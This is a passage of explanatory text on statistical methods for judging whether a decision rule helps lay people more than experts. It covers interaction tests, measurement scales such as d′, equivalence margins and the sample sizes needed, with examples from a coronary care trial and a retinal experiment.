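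(68 − 56) − (74 − 71) = 9 points

Experts scored higher in both columns, but the rule helped lay people more. With 40 people in each of the four groups and the same spread of scores as in the earlier worked example, the 95% range for the interaction would be about 3 to 15 points. If expertise reversal occurred, the experts' gain would be negative. *The influence of the order and congruency* classes expertise reversal as an *aptitude–treatment interaction*, in which something about the learner changes the effect of the teaching.

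To judge whether a rule helps lay people more than experts, researchers should test the difference between the two groups' gains rather than test each gain separately. Suppose lay people gain 5 points, with a range of 1 to 9, and experts gain 3, with a range of −1 to 7. Only the lay people's gain is statistically significant. But the gains differ by just 2 points, with a range of about −4 to 8, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the rule helps lay people more.

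Whether a rule helps experts as much as lay people can also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose accuracy in a forced-choice task rises from 55% to 67% for lay people and from 85% to 91% for experts. The lay people's gain is twice as large in percentage points, but in *d′* the gains are almost identical (0.44 and 0.43), because each further percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

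### When "no significant difference" means "about the same"

Failing to find a difference between two groups isn't evidence that they learn equally well. The coronary care trial, for example, couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. After adjustment for age, sex and risk, patients' odds of going to the unit were 1.046 times as high in weeks with cards as in weeks without them, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 3.0. If residents without cards sent 53% of patients to the unit, cards could have lowered that to about 29% or raised it to about 77%. Green and Mehr calculated that if the cards had reduced an admission rate of 60% by 10%, they would still have had a 24% chance of finding a difference no larger than the one they saw.

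To claim that two gains are about the same, researchers have to decide in advance on an *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. If they set it at 5 points, they can claim equivalence only if the whole range for the interaction lies between −5 and 5. They normally use the 90% range, which corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one of whether lay people's advantage is less than 5 points and one of whether experts' advantage is.

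The margin should depend on how the rule will be used. A difference of 5 points may not matter for a chess lesson but could matter a lot in cancer diagnosis. The retinal experiment's range of about 4 points either way would fit within a margin of 5 points but not 3, so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the result.

Showing that experts and lay people gain equally from a rule takes many participants. With the spread of scores assumed above and a margin of 5 points, an experiment would need about 118 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true gains were identical. That means about 236 experts, while the retinal experiment had 26. Adjusting for pre-test scores could roughly halve the number needed, because much of the spread comes from lasting differences in ability. Longer tests would also help, up to a point.
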